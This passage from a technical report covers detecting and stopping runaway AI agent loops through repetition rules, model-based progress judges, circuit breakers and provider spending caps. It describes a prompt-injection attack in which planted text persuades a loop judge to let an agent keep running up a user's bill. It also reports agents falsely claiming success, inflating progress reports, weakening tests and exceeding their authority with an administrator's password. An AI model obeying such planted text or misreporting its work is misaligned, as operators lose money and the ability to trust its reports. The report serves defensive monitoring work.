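People post on forums when something annoys them, so these reports can't show how often the detectors are wrong. The user with the repetitive model noted that alarms were rare with Cursor's built-in models and often justified. False alarms may also be rare when an agent follows a fixed procedure. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent for analysing DNA sequences. The agent's repetition rule fired 14 times in six sessions and never during the simplest steps. Each time, the model received an instruction to stop and summarise, which ended the loop in 12 cases.

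### Loops that escape

A rule that looks for exact matches can miss a loop if the arguments change slightly. OpenRouter warns that its detector will miss a loop if the model adds a new timestamp or random value to each call. Changes in the results can cause the same problem. If a test report includes the time it took to run, Crush will give each failure a different fingerprint.

Putting several calls in one reply also hides repetition. Crush makes one fingerprint for the whole reply, so adding a new call or changing the order produces a new fingerprint. Even a loop that repeats exactly can make many calls before the alarm goes off, since an agent that sends 20 identical calls in each reply will have made 200 by the tenth step. OpenRouter counts identical calls in the same turn as one because the model has not yet seen a result. This is a reasonable way to test whether the model is stuck,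 but it undercounts the load on the service receiving the calls.

Repetition detectors usually look at one run or conversation. If an agent starts 100 sub-agents and each submits the same correction twice, the accounting service receives 200 corrections, but no single history contains more than two. OpenHands examines only what has happened since the last user message, so if a framework delivers another agent's replies as user messages, its repetition count will restart with each reply. A detector inside the harness will also miss automatic retries by lower layers of software.

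### Loosening the match

Developers can catch more loops by ignoring some differences between calls. OpenRouter lets them choose which arguments to compare for each tool. If the wholesaler compared only the invoice number in each correction, the detector would catch the 3,690 reworded attempts almost immediately and still allow 3,700 look-ups of different invoices. But it would also stop an agent correcting a long invoice one line at a time. Comparing only the tool's name would catch still more loops, but it would stop the diligent agent at its fourth invoice.

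Chen and colleagues tested a looser definition of repetition by counting near-duplicates, meaning calls to the same tool with different arguments that either returned the same result or involved only a small edit. When Qwen3-8B had its full history, 46.7% of its actions were near-duplicates and 6.6% were exact repeats. Tasks with an exact repeat had 1.62 times the odds of failure of tasks without one, while the corresponding odds ratio for near-duplicates was 0.68. A detector that treated near-duplicates as loops would therefore have raised many more alarms, and more often in runs that were going well.

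Similar wording is also an uncertain sign of a loop. Seah and colleagues flagged attempts in which two consecutive passages of an agent's reasoning shared more than 75% of their words. This rule flagged 55.3% of Model E's attempts, nearly twice as many as the rule for identical calls. It flagged only 3.6% of Model F's, fewer than the rule for identical calls did. Some of Model E's extra cases may be real loops with slightly different calls. In others, the agent may have been describing different work in nearly the same words, as the Cursor user's model did.

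Even a language model can mistake legitimate batch work for a loop. SandyTao520 (2026) found this with Gemini CLI's model-based check, in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*. But a model can at least consider the purpose of the calls. *CANDID* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer's screen, keyboard and mouse. The agent uses a deliberately sensitive rule that also looks for repeating patterns of two to four actions. When the rule fires, a language model checks whether the agent is stuck, and the agent changes course only if the model confirms that it is.

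## Judging whether the work is advancing

Rules that count repeated calls work best if productive agents rarely repeat themselves. In *TokenEconomizer*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected evidence on this by studying Anthropic's Claude Code on 60 programming tasks. The tasks came from six projects, ten from each, in SWE-Bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software. For each failed command or test, the researchers kept the first line of the error, removed numbers, memory addresses and file paths, and checked whether the same error came up more than once in a run.

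| | Repeated an earlier error | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Successful runs | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| Total | 45 | 15 | 60 |

An alarm that went off at every repeated error would have caught nine of the ten failed runs (90% recall), but it would also have gone off in 36 of the 50 successful runs (a 72% false-alarm rate). Only nine of its 45 alarms would have been right, a precision of 20%, compared with 17% for picking runs at random.

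About half the money spent on the 60 tasks was spent after a run's first repeated error, and more than half of that went to runs that later succeeded. Stopping every run at its first repeated error would have roughly halved spending but lost 36 of the 50 successes.

A failed run also need not be a runaway loop. A run failed if the agent's final code did not pass the benchmark's tests, and an agent can submit a wrong answer promptly. The failed runs cost about 2.4 times as much as the successful ones on average, so some of them may have included long unproductive stretches, but Li and colleagues did not label any as runaways. If none were, all 45 alarms would be false for an operator who only wants to stop runaway loops.

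Run length alone is not enough to identify failures either. On Matplotlib, a charting library, failed runs averaged 45 turns and successful ones 20. On Sphinx, a documentation tool, the averages were 36 and 31. A turn limit that suits one project could be far too loose or too strict for the other.

### A guard with several stages

TokenEconomizer is a program that runs alongside a coding agent and tries to reduce its costs. It gives the agent short facts learned from earlier tasks, hides tools the agent doesn't need, and intervenes when a run appears to be stuck. The part that intervenes, called the failure-loop guard, begins by calculating a turn budget from earlier runs on the same project:

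```
budget = 1.25 × P90(number of turns in earlier successful runs)
```

P90 is the 90th percentile, the length that only one successful run in ten exceeded. If P90 is 40 turns, the budget is 50. Using a percentile instead of the maximum prevents one unusually long successful run from inflating the budget.

After each tool call, a fixed rule checks, without any model calls, for repeated errors, a large number of errors, or a run that has passed its budget. If the rule fires, the guard consults a progress judge, a model that reads the run's recent history and decides whether the work is advancing. Going over budget therefore does not end a run by itself. The judge is the same model as the agent and receives the last 24 actions, some running totals, and the length of the run compared with the budget. Its instructions are to let the agent continue if it sees any sign of progress, such as changing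 errors or new hypotheses.

The guard consults the judge at most once every five turns, and each favourable verdict lengthens the gap, up to 20 turns. If the judge finds with a confidence of at least 0.7 that the agent is stuck, the guard restarts the agent with its edits intact and adds a message that describes the repetition and suggests a different approach. The guard ends the run after a second such verdict.

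The guard can also stop a run against the judge's advice. This requires the run to reach 2.5 times its budget and meet three further conditions:

- at least four edits to one file, or edits to at least three files
- at least six error messages
- at least a fifth of the failed outputs repeating an earlier error

In one task on Sphinx, the agent edited the same file 11 times in 18 turns without running a test, and hit the same error three times. The judge classified the agent as stuck with 0.72 confidence, barely above the threshold. After the guard's message, the agent read the existing tests, ran them and finished in 31 turns. Without the guard, the agent also succeeded at the same task, but took 42 turns and 18 edits. If a guard had stopped the run at turn 18, it might therefore have prevented an eventual success.

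### How well the guard worked

Li and colleagues tested the whole system on 277 SWE-Bench tasks with five combinations of agent and model. Average costs fell by between 18.4% and 30.9%, including the cost of the judge. The success rate rose in four of the five combinations and fell by one percentage point in the other. They also tested the guard on its own with Claude Code.

| Model | Success with neither | Success with guard alone | Saving from guard alone | Success with whole system | Saving from whole system |
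|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 76.2% | 7.1% | 76.0% | 23.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 74.0% | 72.6% | 5.4% | 73.0% | 30.9% |

The guard accounts for a small part of the savings, because most runs never needed it. The published averages imply that in one pass through the 277 tasks with Sonnet 5, the guard consulted the judge about 65 times, redirected the agent 26 times and stopped eight runs. With Opus 4.8, the figures were about 79, 29 and ten.

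Li and colleagues do not report how many of the stopped runs would have succeeded. Even if all of them would have, the guard would have wrongly stopped only 3% to 4% of tasks. The success rate with Opus 4.8 fell by 1.4 points, or about four tasks, so four mistaken stops out of the ten could explain the drop. But redirections can also help or harm a run, and the results varied by about half a point between repetitions. With Sonnet 5, the redirections may have rescued more runs than the stops lost.

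Setting the budget also requires knowing which earlier runs succeeded. The benchmark's tests supplied that information, but an operator would need another source, such as a person who accepts or rejects the finished work. A run that the guard stops can never count as a success, so if tasks gradually become longer, the guard could keep stopping the runs that would have raised its budget.

The guard's settings would also need to change for much longer runs. Suppose the wholesaler's agent has a budget of 500 turns, based on ordinary nights, and makes one call per turn. On the night with 3,700 invoices, the diligent agent would pass 500 turns soon after ten in the evening. The guard would then consult the judge about 175 times before morning. If each consultation had an independent 1% chance of wrongly finding the agent stuck, there would be a 52% chance of at least two such verdicts, which is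 enough to end the run.

The forced stop could also interrupt an agent that is working normally. An agent that saves its results to a file as it works would soon make four edits, and six errors in 4,000 calls would be unremarkable. If the totals cover the whole run, a few timeouts with the same message could meet the last condition. The wholesaler could avoid most of this by setting a budget for each invoice instead of each night, which would also catch the stuck agent quickly.

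### The judge that had not seen the request

TokenEconomizer doesn't give its judge the text of the task. Gemini CLI's model-based check once lacked the task text too, which helps explain why it flagged batch work as loops. SandyTao520 lists two examples of such work: adding headers to many files and reorganising code across several files. In both cases, the agent repeats nearly the same action because the user asked for it, and a judge can't determine that from the recent turns alone.

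The instructions to the judge made the problem worse. They used vague phrases such as "a decent number of times", and they allowed for gradual progress within one file but not across several. They also didn't tell the judge to compare the calls' arguments, so editing 50 different files could look like making the same edit 50 times.

The Gemini CLI project adopted a correction on 2 March 2026. The judge now receives the user's original request and is instructed to compare file paths, line numbers and content. Its instructions exempt batch work across files, repeated builds and debugging that is making progress. The first check now comes after 40 turns instead of 30, and the default gap between checks is ten turns instead of three.

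These changes address plausible causes, but the project published no figures for how often the judge was wrong before or after. The correction came with 51 automated tests, including two new ones which confirm that the program passes on the user's request when there is one and omits it when there isn't. They do not test whether the judge's verdicts improved. False alarms had already led SandyTao520 (2026) to propose a setting in January that turns loop detection off.

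An automated reviewer warned that passing the user's text to the judge could let someone manipulate the judge, and rated the concern as high severity. The attack would be a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text it should treat as data. For example, a user might paste in a stranger's bug report, in which the stranger claims that hundreds of identical attempts are normal for this task. The judge might then let the agent continue, which would help an attacker trying to run up the user's bill.

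SandyTao520 responded by putting the request between labels that mark it as the user's text. The labels help a model tell the request from its own instructions, but they can't force it to ignore a persuasive sentence. For July, the release notes for Gemini CLI (2026) list another measure against endless loops and prompt injection but don't explain how it works.

TokenEconomizer gives an attacker less opportunity by withholding the task from its judge. The judge doesn't receive the contents of files either, but it does receive commands and error messages, which can contain text that an outsider wrote. It also has to assess a long series of similar edits without the request that would show whether the user wanted them. An operator could give the judge a short plan declared in advance, like the wholesaler's, instead of the whole request. That would leave much less room for planted instructions,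 as long as the plan doesn't come from the documents the agent is reading.

*feat(loop-reduction): implement iterative loop detection and model feedback*, by another Gemini CLI contributor, aishaneeshah, reduced the harm from false alarms. The first alarm now sends the agent a message asking it to confirm that it is making progress, and the second ends the run. The second alarm counts even if it is for a different kind of loop, so two unrelated false alarms could still end a long, productive run.

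### Training a model to find the faulty step

The judges in TokenEconomizer and Gemini CLI are general-purpose models with special instructions. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model to recognise runs that had gone wrong. They also wanted it to identify the step where the trouble began, so that an agent could go back to that step instead of starting again.

Training required many examples of bad runs, which the researchers made from good ones. They took a successful run, planted an error at a chosen step, and had a language model continue from there. Some errors made the agent fail its task. Others added a loop or a detour to a run that still succeeded, or made the agent carry on when the task was impossible or already finished. This produced 31,742 abnormal runs, each paired with its original. People who reviewed 500 examples agreed with the labeled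 error type 96.2% of the time and with the labeled location 94.5% of the time.

The researchers set aside a tenth of the runs for testing. To get credit for finding an error, a model had to name the right step and give a roughly correct description of what went wrong.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Found the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 67.8% | 28.5% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.6% | 64.7% | 9.1% |
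| Qwen3-4B | 79.1% | 69.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2% | 69.6% | 5.8% |
| TrajAD, a trained version of Qwen3-4B | 82.9% | 82.5% | 53.8% |

Training helped, especially with finding the error, and some of the skill carried over to unfamiliar work. A model trained without any tasks in which an agent acts in a simulated physical world detected anomalies in those tasks almost as well as a model trained on the full set, but it found the error in 38% of cases, compared with 53% for the fully trained model.

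The largest model Liu and colleagues tested has eight billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. This evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that general-purpose models cannot locate errors whatever their size. Their comparison supports training a small model if cost or speed rules out a large one, but it doesn't show how TrajAD compares with the most capable models.

The test also differs from live monitoring in ways that probably make TrajAD look more accurate than it would be in use. A language model wrote everything after the planted error in each abnormal run, while the normal runs are unedited originals, so TrajAD may partly have learned to detect the difference in writing. Abnormal runs also made up half of the test. If the precision and recall describe the abnormal runs, TrajAD wrongly flagged about 17% of the normal ones. At that rate, if only 2% of runs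 were abnormal, about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

TrajAD defines a run as inefficient if it could have reached the same result in fewer steps, which is a much broader category than runaway loops. It would include the wholesaler's diligent agent if some of its second look-ups were unnecessary. The planted loops are also harmless in that the agent leaves them and finishes the task. A detector that finds them could help improve an agent, but an operator should not stop a run every time it finds one.

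### Confirming a loop before acting

The desktop agents in *CANDID*, from researchers at Hanyang University in South Korea, also change course only after a model has confirmed a loop. In the main tests, a rule triggers this check when an agent is about to repeat an action for the third time within a short window, for example by clicking near the same spot. The agent's own model then checks for a loop using the screen and the recent history. *CANDID* withholds the reason the rule fired, in case it biases the answer. If the model confirms the loop, the agent proposes four possible next actions, and *CANDID* discards those that would continue the loop.

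CANDID raised the success rates of three small models by between 2.0 and 4.5 percentage points on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a collection of everyday computer tasks. Not all of this came from loop detection, because CANDID can also check an agent's claim that it has finished. The largest gain, 4.5 points, was with OpenCUA-7B, which used only the check on finishing. The clearest evidence for loop detection comes from Qwen3-VL-8B, which used only that feature. Its success rate rose from 32.8% to 34.8% with a limit of 50 steps, a small gain given that repeated trials varied by about one point.

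With a larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the check confirmed a loop at 27% of all steps. The agent had at least one confirmed loop in 192 tasks and still completed 34 of them (18%). Its overall success rate was 39%, so a confirmed loop was a meaningful sign of trouble, but stopping every such run would have lost the 34 successes. The paper does not report how many of the rule's alarms the model rejected, so it is hard to tell how much the second stage contributes.

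Another result suggests that the model is not a very good filter. When the rule fired on the second similar action instead of the third, Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate fell back to 33.0%, almost the same as without CANDID. The model still had to confirm each loop before anything happened, so it apparently confirmed many cases of useful repetition, such as scrolling further down a page.

Small models also had trouble acting on a warning. In a comparison system that only told the agent it was stuck, the agent repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time. CANDID raised the success rate more than written warnings did, perhaps because it removes the repeated action from the agent's choices. More capable models may respond better to written warnings, as the coding agent did in the Sphinx example.

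### What counts as progress

All these judges need some definition of progress, but the definitions in use are often loose. The prompt in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) defines an agent as stuck if it "failed to make meaningful progress for several steps", which leaves the model to judge what is meaningful. The same prompt requires the summary "Agent completed task successfully" whenever the agent was not stuck, even though an agent can work steadily towards the wrong answer without getting stuck.

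*Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a more specific scale. A judge scores each turn from 0 to 1, where 0 means an entirely new direction and higher scores mean the agent is repeating earlier searches, code or reasoning. The scale measures novelty more than progress. An agent that tried a different useless idea every turn would score near 0, the best possible result, while the wholesaler's diligent agent could score poorly for looking up 3,700 invoices in the same way.

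An operator can supplement such judgements with signs that are easier to check. Each of the four signs in the table can be good evidence for some tasks and misleading for others.

| Signal | Most useful when | Misleading when |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | The tests cover the whole task and the agent can't alter them | A large change fails every test until the last piece is in place, or the agent weakens the tests |
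| New information | The agent is looking for something specific | Every result is new but irrelevant, or the purpose of a check is to confirm that nothing has changed |
| Changed state | The task is to alter files, records or settings | The agent keeps undoing its own changes, or the task only involves reading |
| Items completed | The list is fixed and someone can verify each item | The agent marks unfinished items as done, or one item takes much longer than the rest |

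Test results are among the best signals for software, because the code either passes or it doesn't. Even when the number of passing tests stays the same, a change in the error message can mean that the agent has fixed one fault and reached the next. The absence of test runs is also informative. In the Sphinx example, the agent ran no tests in the first 18 turns, and TokenEconomizer's message to the agent pointed this out.

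Checking for new information would expose the wholesaler's stuck agent, but it is less useful for an agent that researches suppliers on the web. There is always another page to read, so the agent could collect new facts all night without getting closer to a recommendation. It would be better to count how many of the questions in the original request the agent can now answer, but somebody has to check the answers.

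Changes of state are easy to count, but the counts can easily be misread. TokenEconomizer treats many edits to the same file as a possible sign of trouble, although a difficult repair may need them. The wholesaler's diligent agent might change nothing in the accounting service all night if its job is only to compare records and write a report. The agent that used an administrator's password, by contrast, would change thousands of records and appear very productive. A judge assessing progress could approve that run and miss that the agent had exceeded its authority.

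For the wholesaler, the number of invoices completed is the best signal. The diligent agent's count would keep rising, while the stuck agent's would stay at 310. But the count should come from the accounting service's records, or from a check of the agent's report, because agents sometimes report unfinished work as complete.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that the agent falsely claimed success in 45% to 48% of its failures in some customer-service tests, but in only 3% in another set. Language models were poor at spotting these false claims. Given a random false claim and a random true one, the best model rated the false one more suspicious at most 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 83%. Giving the models the full task specification did not raise the best result above 65%, so a more detailed prompt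 may not solve the problem.

An agent's own progress reports are also unreliable. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) compared models' reports with the state of the task. The reports could change when the conditions for continuing changed, even though the task had not advanced. In one run, the model reported that it had finished, and the system stopped before the goal was met. A false report that work remains could keep an agent running after it has finished.

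### Work without visible results

Open-ended research is the hardest case because there may be no list of items to complete and no test to pass until the end. An agent searching for a mathematical proof could spend six hours ruling out approaches. From outside, this would look much like six hours of aimless work, and the agent itself may not know which it is doing. A long stretch without results is therefore weak evidence that the agent is stuck.

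Some open-ended work does have a number to improve, such as the speed of a program. In a small pilot, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each new version of an agent's work: the agent's own judgment, a stronger model's judgment, and a separate measurement of the actual results. When either model judged, a substantial share of the versions it accepted were equal to or worse than the ones they replaced.

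The results improved sharply in the first round under all three methods. When the agent judged its own work, they then declined as it accepted a series of plausible but harmful changes. The stronger model prevented some of this decline. The external measurement prevented all of it, which follows from the design, since the system kept only changes that improved the measurement. The pilot covered one kind of open-ended task, with three repetitions of each method, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But it illustrates how a run can produce new work in every round while its results get worse.

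An operator who has nothing useful to measure can ask for intermediate results that someone can check. An agent working on a proof could record each approach it has ruled out and why. If the same approach keeps reappearing with no new reason to try it, the agent may be stuck in a loop. A growing list of properly eliminated approaches is better evidence of work than a high call count, but it doesn't mean the remaining approaches will succeed, so the operator still has to decide how many more hours the answer is worth.

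## Circuit breakers, spending limits and softer interventions

The accounting agent that Mandiant investigated spent about $50,000 in less than an hour, and much of that could have gone before a person read an alert and worked out how to stop it. Operators therefore often let software respond first, by blocking calls or refusing to spend more, though this does harm if the agent was working properly.

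### The circuit breaker

Programs that depend on each other over a network had a similar problem long before agents. If one service stops responding, the programs that call it wait for replies, run short of memory or connections, and can fail too. Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* popularised a remedy, the circuit breaker, which blocks further calls after repeated failures and later tests whether to resume. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, builds a simple one with three states:

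```
closed:     let calls through; after 5 failures in a row, open
open:       refuse every call; after a waiting period, half-open
half-open:  let one trial call through; if it succeeds, close
            if it fails, open again
```

The names come from electrical wiring, where current flows only through a closed circuit. In Fowler's example, any successful call resets the failure count. Other breakers trip when, say, half of all calls fail, or have separate thresholds for different errors. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes a version that counts failures within a set period.

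All these versions detect trouble only when it produces failed calls. Two agents that keep asking each other for clarification get a valid reply every time, so the failure count stays at zero. Fowler's version could also miss the wholesaler's stuck agent. If the agent reread the invoice after each rejected correction, the successful read would reset the failure count before it passed one. A 50% failure-rate threshold would catch that pattern, but not if the agent made two successful look-ups for each rejected correction. The rejections might not even count as failures, since Fowler recommends leaving normal errors to the rest of the program, and the accounting service was working properly when it refused a bad date.

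The trial call is also the wrong test for a stuck agent. Waiting gives an overloaded service time to recover, but it won't correct an invalid date in the agent's request. If every call in a loop succeeds, the trial call will succeed too, and the loop will resume.

A breaker for agents therefore has to count something other than errors, such as cost, repeated work or calls without progress. The wholesaler could use a rule like this:

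```
after each call:
    spent = spent + cost of the call
    if the accounting service shows a newly finished invoice:
        idle_calls = 0
    otherwise:
        idle_calls = idle_calls + 1
    if spent > spending limit, or idle_calls > 20:
        open the breaker
```

This would stop the stuck agent 21 calls after its last finished invoice, instead of letting it make 3,690. The diligent agent could work all night, but if it saved its 300 repeat look-ups for the end, the breaker would trip on the 21st unless the rule also counted a finished recheck as progress.

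Fowler notes that a program also needs a plan for when the breaker is open, such as queuing a card payment to deal with later. The wholesaler could give each invoice its own breaker. When one trips, the program would put that invoice on a list for a person and let the agent start the next. A false alarm would then delay one invoice rather than the whole backlog.

### From one step to a whole account

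Limits can cover anything from a single call to everything a customer buys from a provider.

| Scope | Typical limit | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Time or cost of one call | Any number of cheap calls |
| Run | Total turns, hours or dollars | A program that starts a new run whenever one ends |
| Agent | Dollars per day across all its runs | Other agents, or a thief using the key elsewhere |
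| Account | Dollars per month for a key, project or organisation | A fast loop early in the month, or spending with another company |
| Provider | The most a provider lets the customer spend | Any loss below a ceiling meant for heavy legitimate use |

Suppose an agent checks once a minute whether a correction has gone through, and the answer is always "pending". The first check costs two cents. Each later one costs 0.02 cents more than the last, because the agent resends a longer history:

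```
cost of call k      = $0.02 + $0.0002 × (k − 1)
total for n calls   = $0.02 × n + $0.0001 × n × (n − 1)
```

A $20 cap on the run would stop the agent at call 359, just under six hours after the start. That call costs only about nine cents, so a cap of 50 cents per call would let the agent continue for about 40 hours and spend $624. If the harness condensed the history from time to time, calls might never reach 50 cents.

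Rate limits would not catch this loop either. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token bucket, an allowance that requests use up and that refills continuously up to a maximum. A loop making one request a minute would hardly reduce it, while a diligent agent could exhaust it in a short burst and start receiving errors.

Automatic retries need their own limit, because they multiply when several layers of software each try again. A retry budget is a limit that the layers share. With a budget of five retries, the database would receive at most six attempts, but each layer would have to pass on the number of retries already used. A budget can also be a percentage of traffic. At 10%, the wholesaler's 4,000 requests could cause at most 400 retries, even if the accounting service went down completely.

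Sub-agents can escape a limit in much the same way. Suppose an agent may make 200 calls and uses 20 of them to start sub-agents. If each sub-agent gets a fresh limit of 200, the run can make 4,200 calls. If each of those sub-agents starts 20 more, the total rises to 84,200, even though no agent has exceeded its limit. For the Codex agent that reportedly launched 826 child tasks in July, a cap of $100 on each task would have allowed a bill of up to $82,600.

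To fix this, sub-agents should draw on their parent's remaining allowance. The program that keeps the balance should set money aside before each call and return what the call doesn't use. If it only subtracts the cost afterwards, 20 sub-agents could all check at the same moment, find the same $5 available and each spend it, for a total of $100.

### Which provider limits stop requests

Some provider controls only send a warning. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a spend alert, which sends a notification while requests continue, from a hard limit, which makes requests fail. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* makes a similar distinction, as does Google's *Billing* for customers who use Gemini through the AI Studio website. A "budget" can be either kind, and Jesse Davies's A$10 budget turned out to be only an alert.

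| Control | What it covers | At the limit | Possible overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | A project or organisation | Sends a notification | No limit of its own |
| OpenAI hard limit | A project or organisation | Requests fail | Small, according to OpenAI |
| Google Cloud alert | Depends on the budget | Sends a notification | No limit of its own |
| Google Cloud spend cap | One service in one project | New requests stop | Spending before the cap takes effect, plus requests already under way |
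| AI Studio project cap | Gemini in one project | New requests stop | About ten minutes of spending, and possibly more for long agent sessions |

OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* also lists an error code for a hard limit on a single key. A limit that narrow is useful if each agent has its own key. Mistral offers a monthly cap on each workspace and rejects requests above it, as its *Usage limits* explains.

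At the pace of Mandiant's accounting agent, a ten-minute delay in enforcing a spending cap would add about $8,300 in charges. The customer pays for spending during the delay, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. The agent would reach a $2,000 monthly cap in less than three minutes, so most of the loss would come after that point.

Final billing figures take even longer. Google Cloud usually has actual costs within a day, but not always, so its spend caps for some services use faster estimates based on list prices. A customer with a discount may therefore reach the cap before actually spending that much. Operators can also make their own estimates. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway between developers and the model provider that enforces each developer's cap using its own cost estimates instead of waiting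 for the provider's bill.

A spending cap may also not cover the largest charges. Google Cloud's spend caps cover only Gemini and three other services and do not pause storage or servers that a customer has already rented. An agent that rented too many servers, as in the DN42 case, could keep incurring charges after a cap had stopped its model calls.

Automatic top-ups weaken the limit set by a prepaid balance. On a prepaid Gemini account, requests stop when the balance reaches zero, apart from some delay. Auto-reload adds credit whenever the balance falls below a chosen amount. If a customer starts with $130 and adds $100 each time the balance drops below $30, a loop could keep spending until the card payment failed or the account reached another limit. Google also offers a monthly limit on automatic purchases. A $300 limit would hold the loop's spending to about $430. Anthropic similarly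 lets owners of its Team plans combine auto-reload with an organisation-wide monthly spending limit.

Providers' spending ceilings can rise as a customer spends more. Google caps Gemini spending at $250 a month for its lowest paid tier and $2,000 for the next. An account moves to the second tier automatically once it has paid $100 and three days have passed since its first payment. Once it has paid $1,000 and 30 days have passed, the cap is at least $20,000. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* explains that OpenAI also moves customers to higher tiers as their spending grows. This is separate from any hard limit a customer sets. A customer who relies on the provider's ceiling may therefore have much less protection after a few busy months.

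The controls that providers offer also change. In the forum thread *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, OpenAI customers reported that an enforced limit they had relied on was gone. According to Torii, a software company, hard limits returned on 22 July 2026. Operators would benefit from occasionally testing a limit by setting it very low on a spare project and checking that requests fail.

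Even a spending limit that works correctly can cause a loop. OpenAI returns error 429 both when a customer sends requests too quickly and when the customer reaches a hard spending limit. Waiting and retrying makes sense if requests were too frequent, but it won't help with a spending limit until someone raises the limit or a new month begins. The harness needs to check the more detailed code that comes with the error, or it may keep retrying for hours.

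Limits that cover many projects also interrupt other work. When a prepaid Gemini balance runs out, every key in every project on that billing account stops, so one looping research agent could shut down a customer service tool. Smaller limits on each agent make this less likely. No provider can cap a customer's total spending across several companies, because only the operator can add it up. Torii points out that AWS can cap a single run on Bedrock, its service for AI models, but has no record of what the same customer spends on Gemini.

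### Softer responses

Cutting off an agent is one of several possible responses to an alarm. These responses do different amounts of harm when the alarm is false, and most of them don't affect a thief who has copied the agent's key.

| Response | Harm to a diligent run | Effect on a runaway loop | Effect on a thief with a copied key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the agent | A little text, perhaps a needless change of approach | Works if the agent changes course | None |
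| Slower service | The work finishes late | Costs build up more slowly | Slows the thief if the limit applies to the key |
| Pause for approval | The work waits for an answer | Stops it | None |
| Revoked credentials | Everything using them stops | Stops access, though the agent may keep trying | Ends access through that key |
| Termination | Lost work or half-finished changes | Stops it unless something restarts the agent | None |

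An operator needs more evidence before using a response that would do more harm if mistaken. An unnecessary message does little harm, so an operator can send one on weak evidence. TokenEconomizer, for example, redirects an agent first and normally ends the run only after a second verdict that the agent is stuck.

Slowing an agent down can do nearly as much harm as stopping it when its work has a deadline. If the accounting service limited the wholesaler to one request a minute, a loop would cost about a seventh as much per hour, but the diligent agent's 4,000 requests would take almost three days instead of nine hours, which is too late for a job due by morning.

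A pause has a similar problem at night, because nobody may answer until six. The wholesaler could reduce the harm by pausing only the agent's changes to records and letting it keep reading and comparing invoices. Approval also works only if the person has enough information to decide. "The agent has made 2,000 calls. Continue?" doesn't give them enough. They could decide easily if the message were "The agent has submitted invoice 1042 for the 20th time and received the same error."

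### An experiment with automatic messages

*Same Model, Different Harness* reports an August 2026 experiment on a package of changes that included automatic messages to the agent. An open model, Qwen3.6, attempted 169 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified once with each of two harnesses, with eight minutes per attempt. The ordinary harness kept the full history and ended the run when that history no longer fitted in the model's context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. The modified harness shortened old tool results, corrected some predictable command mistakes, and sent a message when a fixed rule detected repeated or stalled work. In one run, the agent repeated an earlier call without having edited any source code, and it received a message to stop repeating itself and change its approach.

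With a context window of 20,480 tokens, the package raised the number of tasks Qwen3.6 solved from 43 to 72. On average, the agent's changes fixed 49% of the required tests, up from 28%. Three other models also improved, one of them from 22 solved tasks to 53. With a window of 262,144 tokens, however, Qwen3.6 solved 102 tasks without the package and 101 with it.

The messages probably account for only part of the improvement. In the small-window test, the rule fired in 31 of the 169 sessions, while the harness shortened old results in 140. The package solved 34 tasks that the ordinary version did not, so at least three of those successes did not depend on the messages. The package brought no gain with the large window, which also suggests that the main benefit was making room for more work. The study proposes a test that changes only the messages, which would settle the question.

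On SWE-bench Pro, a separate set of 316 programming tasks, the rule fired in 153 sessions and the harness responded 633 times, or about four times per affected session, so one message was evidently often not enough. The package still raised the number of solved tasks from 31 to 72. The experiment gives no reason to avoid messages, but it doesn't establish how many loops they end.

### Stopping without leaving a mess

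Stopping an agent between two related changes can leave records inconsistent. Suppose the wholesaler's agent marks an invoice as paid and then records which payment covered it. If a spending cap blocks the model after the first change, the agent never makes the second. Even though the cap worked as intended, someone has to find and repair the incomplete record.

A database transaction avoids this by applying all of a group of changes or none of them. If the accounting service doesn't offer transactions, the harness can instead let the agent finish the current invoice but not start another. This requires a small reserve below the spending limit. It also requires that finishing the invoice is safe, which may not be true if an outsider controls the agent.

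An agent that resumes may repeat an action that already succeeded. If the connection failed just after the agent sent a payment, its history might contain an error even though the payment went through, and trying again could pay the supplier twice. An idempotency key prevents this by attaching a unique label to the request, so that a service that supports such keys carries out the request only once even if it receives it again. Without a key, the agent should check the accounting service's current records before repeating anything.

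The operator should also remove the cause of the loop before restarting, for example by correcting the bad date or setting that invoice aside. A cautious restart would allow perhaps 20 calls and raise the limit only if the agent finished more invoices. This works like a half-open breaker, but it tests for progress instead of whether a call succeeds. Removing a limit altogether is more dangerous. If a Google Cloud customer manually lifts a spend cap, the cap will not trip again that month unless the customer also raises the amount.

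Speed matters most when an agent could do serious damage. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks every job on the company's research computers in which a model produces output. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. If the system fails, model output also stops, which puts safety ahead of uninterrupted work.

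The 35 seconds start when a person or an automated system decides to intervene, and detecting the problem and reaching that decision could take far longer. A loop at the pace of Mandiant's accounting agent would make about 146 more calls in those 35 seconds. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and let the test continue, and a faster switch would not have changed that decision. Halting a model's output also doesn't reverse what it has already done, and may not stop a program it has started elsewhere.

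### First steps for a loop and for a compromise

An operator who suspects a loop should usually start by pausing the run and keeping its history. The agent's credentials can stay in place, because nobody else has them and revoking a shared key would interrupt other work. The operator can then find the last finished item, fix whatever blocked the next one, and resume the run.

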